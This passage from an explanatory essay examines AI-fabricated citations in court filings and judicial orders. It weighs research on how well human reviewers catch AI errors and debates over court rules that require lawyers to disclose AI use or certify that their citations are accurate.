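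The guidance is relevant to many judges. Williams cites a survey of federal judges in which more than 60% of the 112 respondents reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% reported using AI for legal research. The sample is small, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

### Who can catch a judge's error, and what a party can do

The losing side's lawyers found the errors in both of the withdrawn rulings. They had a reason to read closely, and they knew the record. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a quotation is false, but only somebody who knows the case file is likely to notice that a cited declaration doesn't exist. The winning side also knows the file but has little incentive to look for errors. A self-represented litigant who loses may assume that the judge's citations are correct.

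A party can usually prove that a judge's order contains an error but not what caused it. No rule gives litigants access to a judge's drafts or a clerk's chatbot history, and courts have long treated such material as confidential. California law preserves AI drafts of police reports, even for minor crimes such as bicycle theft, but the AI draft of a court order can be lost, even if the order suspends a state law.

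The quickest remedy is to ask the judge to correct the ruling. In the federal trial courts, a judge can revise most rulings at any time before final judgment. After judgment, a party has 28 days to ask the judge to alter it, and a separate rule lets the judge correct clerical mistakes. For any of these, the party needs only a clear list of the errors, which is roughly what CorMedix's lawyer supplied. But it is awkward to tell a judge who will decide the rest of the case that the opinion contains invented quotations.

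An appeal is slower and often unavailable at first. CorMedix ordinarily could not have appealed the refusal to dismiss the lawsuit until the case was over, and parties usually can't appeal a temporary restraining order like Wingate's either. An appeals court mainly asks whether the result was right, so it can uphold a ruling supported by a false citation if sound authority supports the same result.

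Judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, so even a judge who never uses AI has to check the citations before signing. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order in a divorce case that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order. The wife pointed out the fabricated citations on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

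Penalties for judges are rarer. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, and judicial immunity generally prevents a litigant from suing a judge for damages over a ruling. Anyone may file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the reviewing judge will dismiss it if it amounts to a challenge to the merits of a decision. A complaint that a judge let software decide the case might avoid dismissal if the person complaining could find evidence of it.

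## How well do human reviewers catch AI mistakes?

Every review rule, whether for briefs, police reports or court orders, assumes that the reviewer will find the mistakes. Few researchers have tested that assumption on legal work. Researchers have run good experiments on how AI affects the speed and quality of law students' writing, but the best measurements of how often professionals catch a machine's errors come from medicine.

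### Two rates and a formula

Researchers who study how people use machines call the goal "appropriate reliance", which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams explains that measuring it for a given tool and task requires knowing both how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output (the catch rate).

A single accuracy score can mislead. Suppose an AI tool makes 100 statements about a trial transcript, 90 right and 10 wrong. A paralegal who approves them all judges 90 correctly. A colleague who checks them approves 81 of the correct statements, wrongly doubts the other nine, and catches seven of the ten errors. She judges only 88 correctly, but a lawyer would much rather file her version because three errors would reach the judge instead of ten. Rechecking each statement she wrongly doubted takes a few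 minutes with the transcript.

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good output. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on the risk scores that some criminal courts use for bail and sentencing. It cites an estimate that about half of the practitioners required to use such tools complied only formally and often decided against the score. In Virginia, judges departed from the scores in ways that favored young defendants and disadvantaged Black defendants.

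For a filing, the number that matters most is how many errors are left after review:

errors that slip through = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate)

If a draft contains 12 errors and the reviewer catches 75% of them, three reach the court. A better tool might make only four errors in the same draft. But if the reviewer comes to trust that tool and catches only 25%, three errors still reach the court.

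The catch rate also depends on the kind of error, so it helps to apply the formula to each kind separately. The numbers below are hypothetical, and the fractions are averages over many similar drafts.

| Kind of error | In the draft | Catch rate | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 4 | 95% | 0.2 |
| Real case, wrongly described | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Missing authority | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
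| All errors | 10 | 60% | 4.0 |

A court that checked only whether the cited cases exist would think this reviewer excellent, but nearly all the remaining errors are harder to see. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) similarly said that misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis AI tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The answer might sound reasonable and cite a real case, but the case would turn out not to support it.

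Even a high catch rate leaves many filings with errors. If a draft has three citation errors and the lawyer has a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. More than a quarter of such filings would still contain an error, and under Florida's rule, each of those lawyers would have made an untrue representation.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of the bias.

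Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the standard scale for how suspicious it looked. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written it. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong.

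Every image came with an AI suggestion, so the higher figures include the benefit of correct suggestions and don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. A hospital would also probably not keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But the opening run of correct answers is realistic. A lawyer who tries a research tool on ten familiar questions and gets ten good answers has had much the same experience as the radiologists. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers check less after this kind of testing.

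A newer experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), produced a much lower number. Pathology experts judged whether the percentage of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate and could change their answers. Over 560 assessments, they switched to agree with the AI 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560).

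That rate is low partly because the 560 assessments include those where the AI's advice was right or agreed with the expert, and nobody could be misled in those. But the pathologists, unlike the radiologists, had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this made the difference, but it is still a good reason for a lawyer to research a question, or a police officer to note down what happened, before reading an AI draft.

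People also defer more to AI when its work is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education. Lawyers checking citations should therefore do better than the radiologists did, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, while a radiologist can't look up the correct reading of a mammogram. Lawyers checking an AI summary of a 2,000-page transcript may not do better. The review also reports that explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong answer, so a lawyer still needs to read a case even if a chatbot has explained why it supports the argument.

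In the medical experiment closest to legal review, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked doctors to review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. Nobody knows whether lawyers would do better with briefs, because the main experiments on legal work did not measure this.

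### Three experiments with law students

The most recent of these experiments took place at the University of Minnesota in autumn 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) tested whether students who used AI early in a project would understand the law less well later. They randomly divided about 100 second- and third-year law students into two groups and gave everyone the same four tasks on an obscure area of property law.

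Students first had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo setting out the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said on the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* podcast that the AI group was told to read the sources and check Gemini's output against them, so this stage included human review. Everyone then worked without AI, answering six multiple-choice questions from memory and spending up to an hour on a second memo that applied the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini.

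The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and took less time. Once it lost the AI, this group understood the law no worse than the other group and wrote better second memos, although the researchers had predicted it would do worse. The advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's first memo, and Schwarcz concludes that the AI had helped students understand the rule. The AI group may also have done better because students could consult their first memo while writing the second, which gave this group better notes.

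In the last stage, which is the most relevant to review, students with weak memos improved them with Gemini, while many with strong memos made them slightly worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, quotes the paper's phrase "a modest deterioration". Schwarcz speculated that the students were tired and short of time, that the AI made their wording subtly less precise, and that writers easily overlook ambiguity in their own text because they know what they meant.

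If Schwarcz is right, even a memo's author, who has just spent hours with the sources, can fail to notice that a chatbot has made it worse. But all the students used AI at this stage, so there was no comparison group revising by hand. Some of the pattern could also be chance. Grading is never perfectly consistent, and a memo that scored unusually well the first time will tend to score a little lower the next, even if the revision did not make it worse.

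The experiment shows that students who use AI and are told to check it can produce better work, but it gives no catch rate. The researchers did not plant mistakes in Gemini's output and count how many the students removed.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan did six assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), Michigan's law school magazine, each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through intermediate steps before answering, and two with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources from a database.

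Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the overall quality of students' work on four of the six assignments, by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. The gains came mostly from clearer, better-organized writing. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the finished work contained 11 hallucinations when students used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

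If every student finished, each tool contributed to 254 assignments, so o1-preview's 11 hallucinations amount to about one per 23 assignments. These are the errors that students missed, the left-hand side of the formula. The model may have produced 11 hallucinations and the students caught none, or it may have produced 110 and they caught 90%. A court deciding how far to trust human review would draw opposite conclusions from those two cases.

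In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 students from nine American law schools to read three complaints and answer detailed questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw AI highlighting of the words that had most influenced the summary, some saw both, and some saw neither. Highlighting alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to under 16. Summaries alone saved no time. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly.

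Nielsen and colleagues deliberately used only complaints whose summaries two expert attorneys had both judged ready to publish, so the students had no bad summaries to catch. The researchers call the effect of AI mistakes a key area for future research. Out of 100 summaries, 58 satisfied both attorneys and 91 satisfied at least one, so the two experts disagreed about 33. Some of that disagreement may have been about style rather than accuracy, but whether even a one-sentence summary passed often depended on who reviewed it.

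In an earlier test of the same software by Norkute and colleagues, two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries for correctness and writing quality. The highlighting cut their average review time from 148 seconds to 83 and increased their trust in the summaries. It may have led them straight to the relevant passages, or they may have checked less carefully, but the researchers had no accuracy score that could distinguish the two. A companion to the 2022 experiment is mildly reassuring because students divided their time between the sections of a complaint in the same way with or without highlighting.

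### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

AI errors can also get past reviewers with more at stake than law students working for a small payment. In April 2026, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, with a reputation to protect, had to explain how such errors had passed its own review.

On April 9, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of the Prince group of companies. A week later, Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, learned that lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found invented and misquoted authorities in it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the main part of the apology letter Dietderich sent to the court on April 18.

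The firm's safeguards were strong on paper. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked who had done so. The training included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required lawyers to check all AI output independently. The firm also had a process for reviewing citations, whether or not AI had supplied them.

According to Dietderich's letter, whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the general citation review then missed the errors. The letter doesn't explain whether the reviewers did this second check badly or skipped part of it. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, describes a schedule attached to the letter with dozens of corrections to several documents, for errors such as wrong page references and misdescribed holdings.

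Dietderich attributed other errors in the motion at least partly to manual work. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found more small errors, including a citation that confused a section of the bankruptcy statute with a procedural rule. The firm's ordinary review had evidently been missing human errors all along. Missing errors matters more when software can add a convincing case that doesn't exist than when the errors are wrong page numbers.

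A single case can't show how often review fails. The public learned of this one because an opponent read the motion closely, and nobody hears about the filings that a firm corrects in time. But the case does show that a policy and mandatory training are poor evidence that anyone checked a filing. Williams gives another example, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), from a federal court in Mississippi. The firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material. The court ordered that lawyer to take courses on AI.

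### Whether Williams's argument defeats review rules

Williams sees such policies as part of a wider mistake, in which legal institutions that lack evidence about how well AI tools work rely instead on procedures such as training, checklists, approvals and human review. Williams examined the rules, policies, bar reports and course materials that guide lawyers and judges in New York, and found that they repeatedly assume evidence that is missing.

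One course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. A state bar report advises legal aid organizations, which have little money or technical staff, to track error rates themselves. The bar's AI committee told lawyers to vet tools for reliability, although it questioned whether lawyers can supervise tools they don't understand and accepted that independent benchmarks were unavailable.

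Researchers have measured error rates for some tools, as Magesh and colleagues did for the 2024 versions of legal research products, but lawyers still lack the catch rate. Without both numbers, nobody can use the formula to estimate how many errors will reach the court.

Williams doubts that ordinary sampling can produce these numbers. In electronic discovery, where software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant, lawyers can check a sample and estimate what share of the relevant ones the software found. But each brief is different, so finding that one is accurate reveals little about the next, which makes a tool's error rate hard to measure.

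Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in a draft and counting how many a reviewer finds, as Biro and colleagues did with doctors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers the same way, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. A law firm could run a similar test on its own lawyers in an afternoon, but it would have to remove the planted errors before filing the draft.

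Litvak's results fit Williams's view that reviewers cannot find omissions without redoing the work. Together, the AI systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

Human reviewers may be different, since doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. A doctor who knows what a patient needs to hear can notice when a message leaves it out. But the doctors missed most errors of both kinds, so the experiment is better evidence against Williams's claim that review can't find omissions than for the view that review works well.

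These findings are not a reason to drop the rules that require review. A lawyer who doesn't know a tool's error rate can still check every citation. Without review, every error in the draft reaches the court, so catching even a quarter to a third of them, as the doctors did, is an improvement. Williams also accepts that review catches some errors, and objects mainly to treating it as sufficient protection.

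The argument does succeed against the claim that human review is sufficient. A court that treats a certificate of review as evidence that a filing is reliable is assuming a high catch rate that nobody has measured, and so is a firm that tells clients its AI work is safe because a person checks it. Williams's diagnosis of the *Withers* case is less convincing. Williams faults the firm's policy for not saying how much verification the task required, but every citation in a court filing needs to be checked. The problem was more likely that the lawyer didn't check them.

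### Green's objection

Any human review helps compared with none, but an agency might not have adopted the AI tool if it couldn't promise that review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by University of Michigan researcher Ben Green, centers on this point and surveys 41 such policies.

Green argues that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look legitimate. An agency can buy a system with known problems, promise that an employee will check its output, and hold the employee responsible when something goes wrong. The agency's leaders and the vendor then avoid the question of whether anyone should use the system.

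Suppose a police officer makes two errors when typing a report. An AI draft of the same report contains six, and the officer catches half of them. The final report then has three errors instead of two. If the department adopted the tool only because officers would review the drafts, the review requirement has led to worse reports. With different numbers the tool would reduce errors, but a department that has measured neither the errors nor the catch rate doesn't know whether its reports have improved.

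Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the decision. The objection is strongest for tools like Draft One, because a police department chooses the product, sets the safeguards and can point to the officer's signature if a report is wrong.

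Green's approach applies less well to lawyers' filings. Lawyers were using ChatGPT before any court wrote a rule about it, and *Mata* suggests that some would keep using it without checking its output. An opponent also has a good reason to look for their mistakes. The approach still has a place in the courts, which can decide that a tool is unfit for a task no matter who reviews the output, as New York's court system did for legal research by its own judges and staff.

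### Checks that work

Green's and Williams's arguments are most persuasive when applied to vague instructions to look over whatever the software produced. Reviewers do better when they have a specific question and know where to find the answer. Williams lists several options for lawyers who find verification burdensome, including breaking up the task and using AI only for the parts they can check.

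The best legal evidence on human review concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. American courts review millions of them a year, many in debt cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit by researchers at Stanford and the University of Chicago of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment. The court had approved all of them, which suggests that unaided human review is not a high standard to beat.

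The researchers then built a tool that compares a case file with a fixed list of legal requirements and gives a recommendation on each, with citations to the file. They tested it on 66 law students. Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without it. The researchers consider the test conservative because the students had more time and resources than court staff normally do.

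The list of requirements partly solves the problem of omissions. A reviewer who only reads the file may never notice that a required document is missing, but one who has to answer whether the file proves that the defendant received the lawsuit will look for the proof. A lawyer can check for some omissions in a brief by asking similar questions, such as whether it cites the latest decision on the point from the court whose rulings bind the judge. Answering that takes a separate search, but the lawyer doesn't have to repeat all the research.

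The improvement in accuracy is an average over the tool's right and wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show how often students caught the wrong ones. The method also suits default judgments unusually well because their requirements are known in advance, whereas nobody can write a complete list of what a good appellate argument should contain. Still, many of the errors that have embarrassed lawyers and judges since 2023 involved questions simple enough for any list, such as whether a cited case exists.

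## Is a separate rule for AI needed?

Even an imperfect check catches some errors, so courts have good reason to make lawyers check their filings. Courts could require this without mentioning AI, and many lawyers and judges think they already do. The Fifth Circuit (2024) published 17 sets of comments on the certificate it proposed in November 2023. Most opposed the certificate or asked for changes, and the dispute still centers on their arguments.

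### Lawyers already answer for what they sign

Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, wrote that pasting unchecked chatbot text into a brief was nothing new. Lawyers could always copy a stranger's brief from the internet without checking whether the law in it was current or even real, and no court had needed a special rule against that. King expected AI rules to be a fad, like "Cabbage Patch Kids, pet rocks, and fidget spinners". Joshua Cottle, of San Antonio, argued that Rule 11 already served the purpose of a separate AI rule, then added a second version of his argument, which ChatGPT had drafted and he had edited.

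But Rule 11 governs only the federal trial courts, and the Fifth Circuit is an appeals court. Layne Kruse and Warren Huang of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright pointed to the appellate rule that requires a signature on every paper. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, added that appeals courts can discipline lawyers for unbecoming conduct and award damages for frivolous appeals. The Fifth Circuit could therefore punish a false citation, but unlike Rule 11, none of these rules lists what a signer must check.

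The Fifth Circuit's notice declining the rule, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, has the same weakness. It tells lawyers to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy "as the rules already require", and cites Appellate Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which is about bankruptcy appeals. The court probably meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, which doesn't mention checking citations either.

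The redundancy argument is stronger in New York. Under the state's existing rules, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that it contains no false statements of material fact and no frivolous legal arguments. In the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), released in January 2026, an advisory committee of more than 40 judges, lawyers, academics and officials considered this duty "unquestionably applicable" to papers prepared with AI.

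Paykin lists six existing ways to deal with a New York lawyer who files invented cases. One is a statute, with roots in a law of 1275, that makes it a misdemeanor for a lawyer to deceive a court and allows triple damages. In January 2026, a New York appeals court needed no AI rule to penalize a lawyer and a client over filings with 23 fabricated cases.

But the Tenth Circuit's clerk said of AI-assisted filings that a power to punish doesn't make lawyers comply, according to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA. Alberto Rodriguez likewise treats the growing number of Rule 11 cases about invented authorities as evidence that the rule doesn't deter lawyers. Rodriguez proposes amending Rule 11, partly by removing the 21-day chance to withdraw a filing when it contains hallucinated law.

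Continuing errors count against AI rules too. In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), Ryan Walter reports that American courts caught more than 1,500 AI hallucinations in three years, over 650 of them in the first five months of 2026. Many judges required disclosure or certificates during that time. Walter argues that another form won't deter a lawyer reckless enough to ignore Rule 11. Neither Rodriguez nor Walter compares courts that require a certificate with similar courts that don't, so the totals can't show whether certificates help.

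### Notice and uniformity

The New York committee responded to the redundancy argument. It didn't expect anyone to have trouble understanding the duty to review a paper, but it proposed a model rule to give judges a uniform standard for the whole court system. The rule would also serve a "vital, additional purpose" by alerting people that AI programs tend to make things up.

Such a warning might have saved Steven Schwartz, who testified in *Mata* that he never thought a case could be made up, but it is less useful to lawyers now. Henry (2025), in *The More Things Change, The More They Stay The Same*, describes *Ader v. Ader*, a New York case in which a lawyer's opponent pointed out false citations and quotations. The lawyer promised it would not happen again, then filed a paper with more than twice as many. He eventually said he had used AI and verified the results but must have missed some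 errors. He already knew about the danger, so he would have learned nothing from a rule that only described it.

Courts can also give notice about AI without requiring a certificate. The Supreme Court of Florida's administrative order *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) lets trial courts teach the public about AI and warn of sanctions, but bars them from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. The Supreme Court called the earlier local requirements "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns", but said they had become a patchwork, and it amended the statewide rule mainly to replace them.

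New York's committee also feared a patchwork of rules, observing that inconsistent orders in the federal courts were hard for lawyers to follow and might discourage useful tools. Yet Part 161 allows each judge to write a different rule. Such discretion can lead to inconsistency. In Illinois, according to Walter, the state's supreme court advised judges not to require disclosure of AI use, but the advice was not binding and several judges require it anyway.

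Uniformity is therefore a good reason to have one rule, but that rule doesn't have to be about AI. Florida got its single rule by leaving AI out of the text. The Tenth Circuit's certificate will be the same for every appeal there, but a lawyer who also practices elsewhere will have one more form to remember.

Opposition may have softened since 2024. The Tenth Circuit received only a few comments on its draft, according to РАПСИ. Lawyers may have grown used to AI rules, or the one-month comment period may have been too short for many to respond.

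### What counts as using AI

David Coale, an appellate lawyer in Dallas, asked the Fifth Circuit when ordinary software becomes generative AI and when a lawyer "uses" it. Drafters still struggle with both questions. For example, a lawyer might read a program's suggested wording and reject it, or accept it and later rewrite all but a few words. Paykin quotes this passage but credits it to Carolyn Elefant, a Maryland lawyer who raised similar doubts. Elefant had used two chatbots to polish the comments she was submitting, but could not tell whether the ordinary search function of her research service also relied on AI.

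The Institute for Justice described a problem for lawyers who work in teams. One lawyer writes an internal research memo that includes a paragraph from Westlaw's AI tool. Months later, a colleague copies the paragraph into a brief and certifies in good faith that nobody used generative AI. The certification is false even if the paragraph is accurate.

The New York committee noted that developers keep building AI into everyday programs, so these examples are more common now than when the commenters wrote. Lawyers might respond by disclosing AI use in every filing, in which case judges would learn nothing from the disclosure. Or they might decide that the court can't have meant everyday software and ignore the rule.

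Careful lawyers may also avoid good tools if they have to disclose using them. Andrew Gould, a Houston appellate lawyer, had begun trying Westlaw's AI search as a second check on ordinary research. Gould would have felt bound to disclose this, and worried that a judge might then read the brief more skeptically. The Institute for Justice thought some lawyers in this position would be tempted to deny using AI, since nobody can reliably detect when a chatbot has tidied up a paragraph.

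Coale expected lawyers to use any such rule against each other. The letter cites a Tennessee case in which one side complained that the other had misused a word processor's double-spacing setting, even though anyone can measure line spacing with a ruler. In a dispute over generative AI, the two sides could submit rival reports from unreliable detection software before the judge reaches the merits.

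Elefant and Thomas Wright, of Houston, also objected that disclosure would expose lawyers' confidential methods. Wright gave the example of a lawyer who asks an AI tool to write the other side's brief to find the weak points in their own. This objection is weaker, because ticking a box reveals neither the request nor its purpose, and Elefant conceded that a lawyer's choice of research tools is probably not protected. The objection would become serious if judges started asking for the prompts.

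As a simple fix, Gould and the Institute for Justice proposed that every filer certify that, if anyone used generative AI, a human had reviewed the resulting text. Lawyers would sign the same statement whether or not they had used AI, so it wouldn't reveal who had, and careful users would have no reason to hide their use. But the lawyer with the old research memo still wouldn't know which paragraph needed review.

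A broad definition of AI does less harm when little depends on whether a tool meets it. Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* quotes Part 161's definition, which covers much of the same software as the one in bill A.8546. But a New York lawyer who is unsure whether a grammar checker counts as AI under Part 161 only has to review the paper carefully, which the lawyer should do anyway. Under A.8546, the same lawyer would not know whether to swear an affidavit.

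### A duty on every citation

Several commenters proposed avoiding the definition by having lawyers vouch for all their authorities, whatever the source. Elefant and Wright each suggested this, and Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in San Antonio, did so jointly with Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI and evidence.

Elefant pointed out that invented cases are older than chatbots. A 1972 Supreme Court opinion quotes an account of a California prisoner who made up citations such as *Aesop v. Fables* and wrote an eloquent decision for each one. Other prisoners believed the decisions were real and began citing them.

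A duty that covers every citation also solves the memo problem, because it applies wherever the paragraph came from. It would have covered the mistakes that Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers made by hand. Florida has adopted this approach. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" that a court had to put the duty in writing, but lawyers who already check their citations can say so with almost no extra work.

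The wording still needs care. Judge Rodriguez and Grossman's draft would have required filers to certify that someone had reviewed all citations "and legal analysis" for accuracy. Coale had objected to the same phrase in the Fifth Circuit's proposal because one side loses every case, and courts don't normally treat a losing analysis as misconduct by the lawyer. A lawyer can check that a brief describes a decision accurately, but can't promise that a contested argument is right.

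The main weakness of a general duty is that it lacks an explicit instruction to recheck a paragraph that software has just rewritten. A short warning beside the rule can supply one. A tool-neutral duty with such a warning would provide most of the benefit of an AI rule without requiring a definition of AI. Grossman went further and later welcomed the Fifth Circuit's decision to adopt nothing. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called it a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

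Walter wants courts to stop relying on lawyers' promises. Filers would attach a copy of every case they cite, and the e-filing system would reject any paper with a copy missing. The National Law Review article argues that this would add little work because lawyers can save each case as they read it. It also argues that an invented case could never pass because it has no text to attach.

Requiring lawyers to file copies of the decisions they cite would not reliably keep out invented cases. In *Mata*, when Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the missing decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. To catch this, the filing system would have to compare each copy with a trusted collection of real decisions, and it would then have little need for the copies. It would also accept a brief that describes a real case wrongly.

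### Self-represented litigants and legal aid

Paykin reports, using Charlotin's database, that self-represented litigants account for most of the AI-tainted filings in American courts. The argument that existing duties are enough is weakest for these litigants. The New York State Unified Court System committee observed that they may not know the court's rules, that some of the rules may not apply to them, and that they don't take the training courses lawyers do. A chatbot can give them a polished brief within minutes, and they often lack the knowledge to spot its errors.

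People without lawyers are also the most likely to get a certificate wrong. Judge Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, requires any party who prepares a filing with generative AI to disclose it and sign a certification. Yeary (2026) notes a decision confirming that this requirement applies to people without lawyers. But some of them won't know that they have used AI. In 2023, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer invented citations from Google's Bard chatbot, which he thought was an improved search engine. Someone with that belief would sign a false statement that they hadn't used AI, thinking it was true.

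The New York committee found that the usual consequence for self-represented litigants is a warning, but a Missouri appeals court dismissed one man's appeal and imposed a $10,000 penalty. The committee doubted that courts could meaningfully restrict these litigants' use of AI, and feared that trying would cut people off from a tool they need. It is exploring plainer guidance, including videos on the court system's help page.

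Checking is also harder for self-represented litigants. Elefant says that even lawyers struggle to obtain unpublished decisions and unreported rulings. A tenant who can't open a case that a chatbot suggested should leave it out. Judges generally read self-represented litigants' papers generously, so a clear account of the facts with no citation usually does less damage than one with a false citation.

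For legal aid lawyers, who represent people unable to pay, the paperwork may be a greater burden than the checking. Suppose a lawyer files 20 short motions a week in eviction cases, all with the same AI-drafted paragraph on the notice a landlord must give. The lawyer can check the paragraph once, then confirm each week that the law hasn't changed. A.8546 would still require 20 affidavits that week, while a large firm that spent the week on one long brief would need only one. The New York committee was already concerned that wealthy litigants and large firms can afford better AI tools than their opponents.

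False filings also cause harm. Alberto Rodriguez lists wasted time and money for courts and opponents, damage to judges' reputations, and the client's lost chance to present a sound argument. The victim may be the weaker party. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the wife had to appeal to overturn a divorce order that relied on two made-up cases from a draft by her husband's lawyer. A tenant without a lawyer might never discover that the landlord's brief cites a case that doesn't exist.

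An exemption from checking would therefore protect some self-represented litigants but harm others. It makes more sense to require the same check of everyone and be flexible about formalities. A judge can give a litigant who forgot a certificate a week to supply it, without excusing an invented case.

### Signing for errors nobody could have found

Gary Sasso, chief executive of the Florida law firm Carlton Fields, opposed the Fifth Circuit's proposal as too weak, calling it "almost worse than no policy at all". A lawyer could have ChatGPT write the whole brief, ask a first-year associate to confirm that the cases exist and are described accurately, and then truthfully certify a human review. Nobody would have done the research that turns up contrary authority or a better argument.

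Sasso blamed software that "cannot think", and compared it to a phone's autocorrect. The comparison is badly out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because an associate who checks only the cases in a draft is unlikely to find cases the tool left out, however capable the tool is. The firm, which had barred generative AI from its legal work, urged the Fifth Circuit to ban it from briefs too, or at least to require the lead lawyer to do the review.

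Requiring the lead lawyer to sign doesn't guarantee that they can find the error, because a research tool may never have shown them the controlling case. A promise of human oversight can then protect those who chose the tool while the signer takes the blame, as Green argues about government algorithms.

Somebody has to answer to the court. Cottle wrote that neither a party nor a lawyer can escape the duty of truthfulness by blaming "their associates, paralegals, or GPTs". A judge can't order a chatbot to correct a brief or to pay for the time an opponent spent looking for a case. Kruse and Huang quoted an official note explaining that appellate papers are signed so that a "readily identifiable attorney or party" takes responsibility for each one.

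A well-written rule can distinguish between being answerable for an error and being at fault for it. A court can reasonably make the signer correct any false statement, and perhaps pay the opponent's costs, even if a careful check would have missed the error. A fine or a disciplinary referral is harder to justify unless a proper check would have found it.

Some of the texts don't make this distinction. Florida's signers represent that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. If one authority is wrong, that representation is untrue, however carefully they checked. The New York committee's draft model rule had signers certify both that they had carefully reviewed the paper and that it contained nothing fabricated. A careful lawyer who missed one fabricated quotation would have signed an untrue statement. Florida's judges can take that care into account, because they must hear from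 the signer before imposing a sanction and don't have to impose one.

### If the models get better

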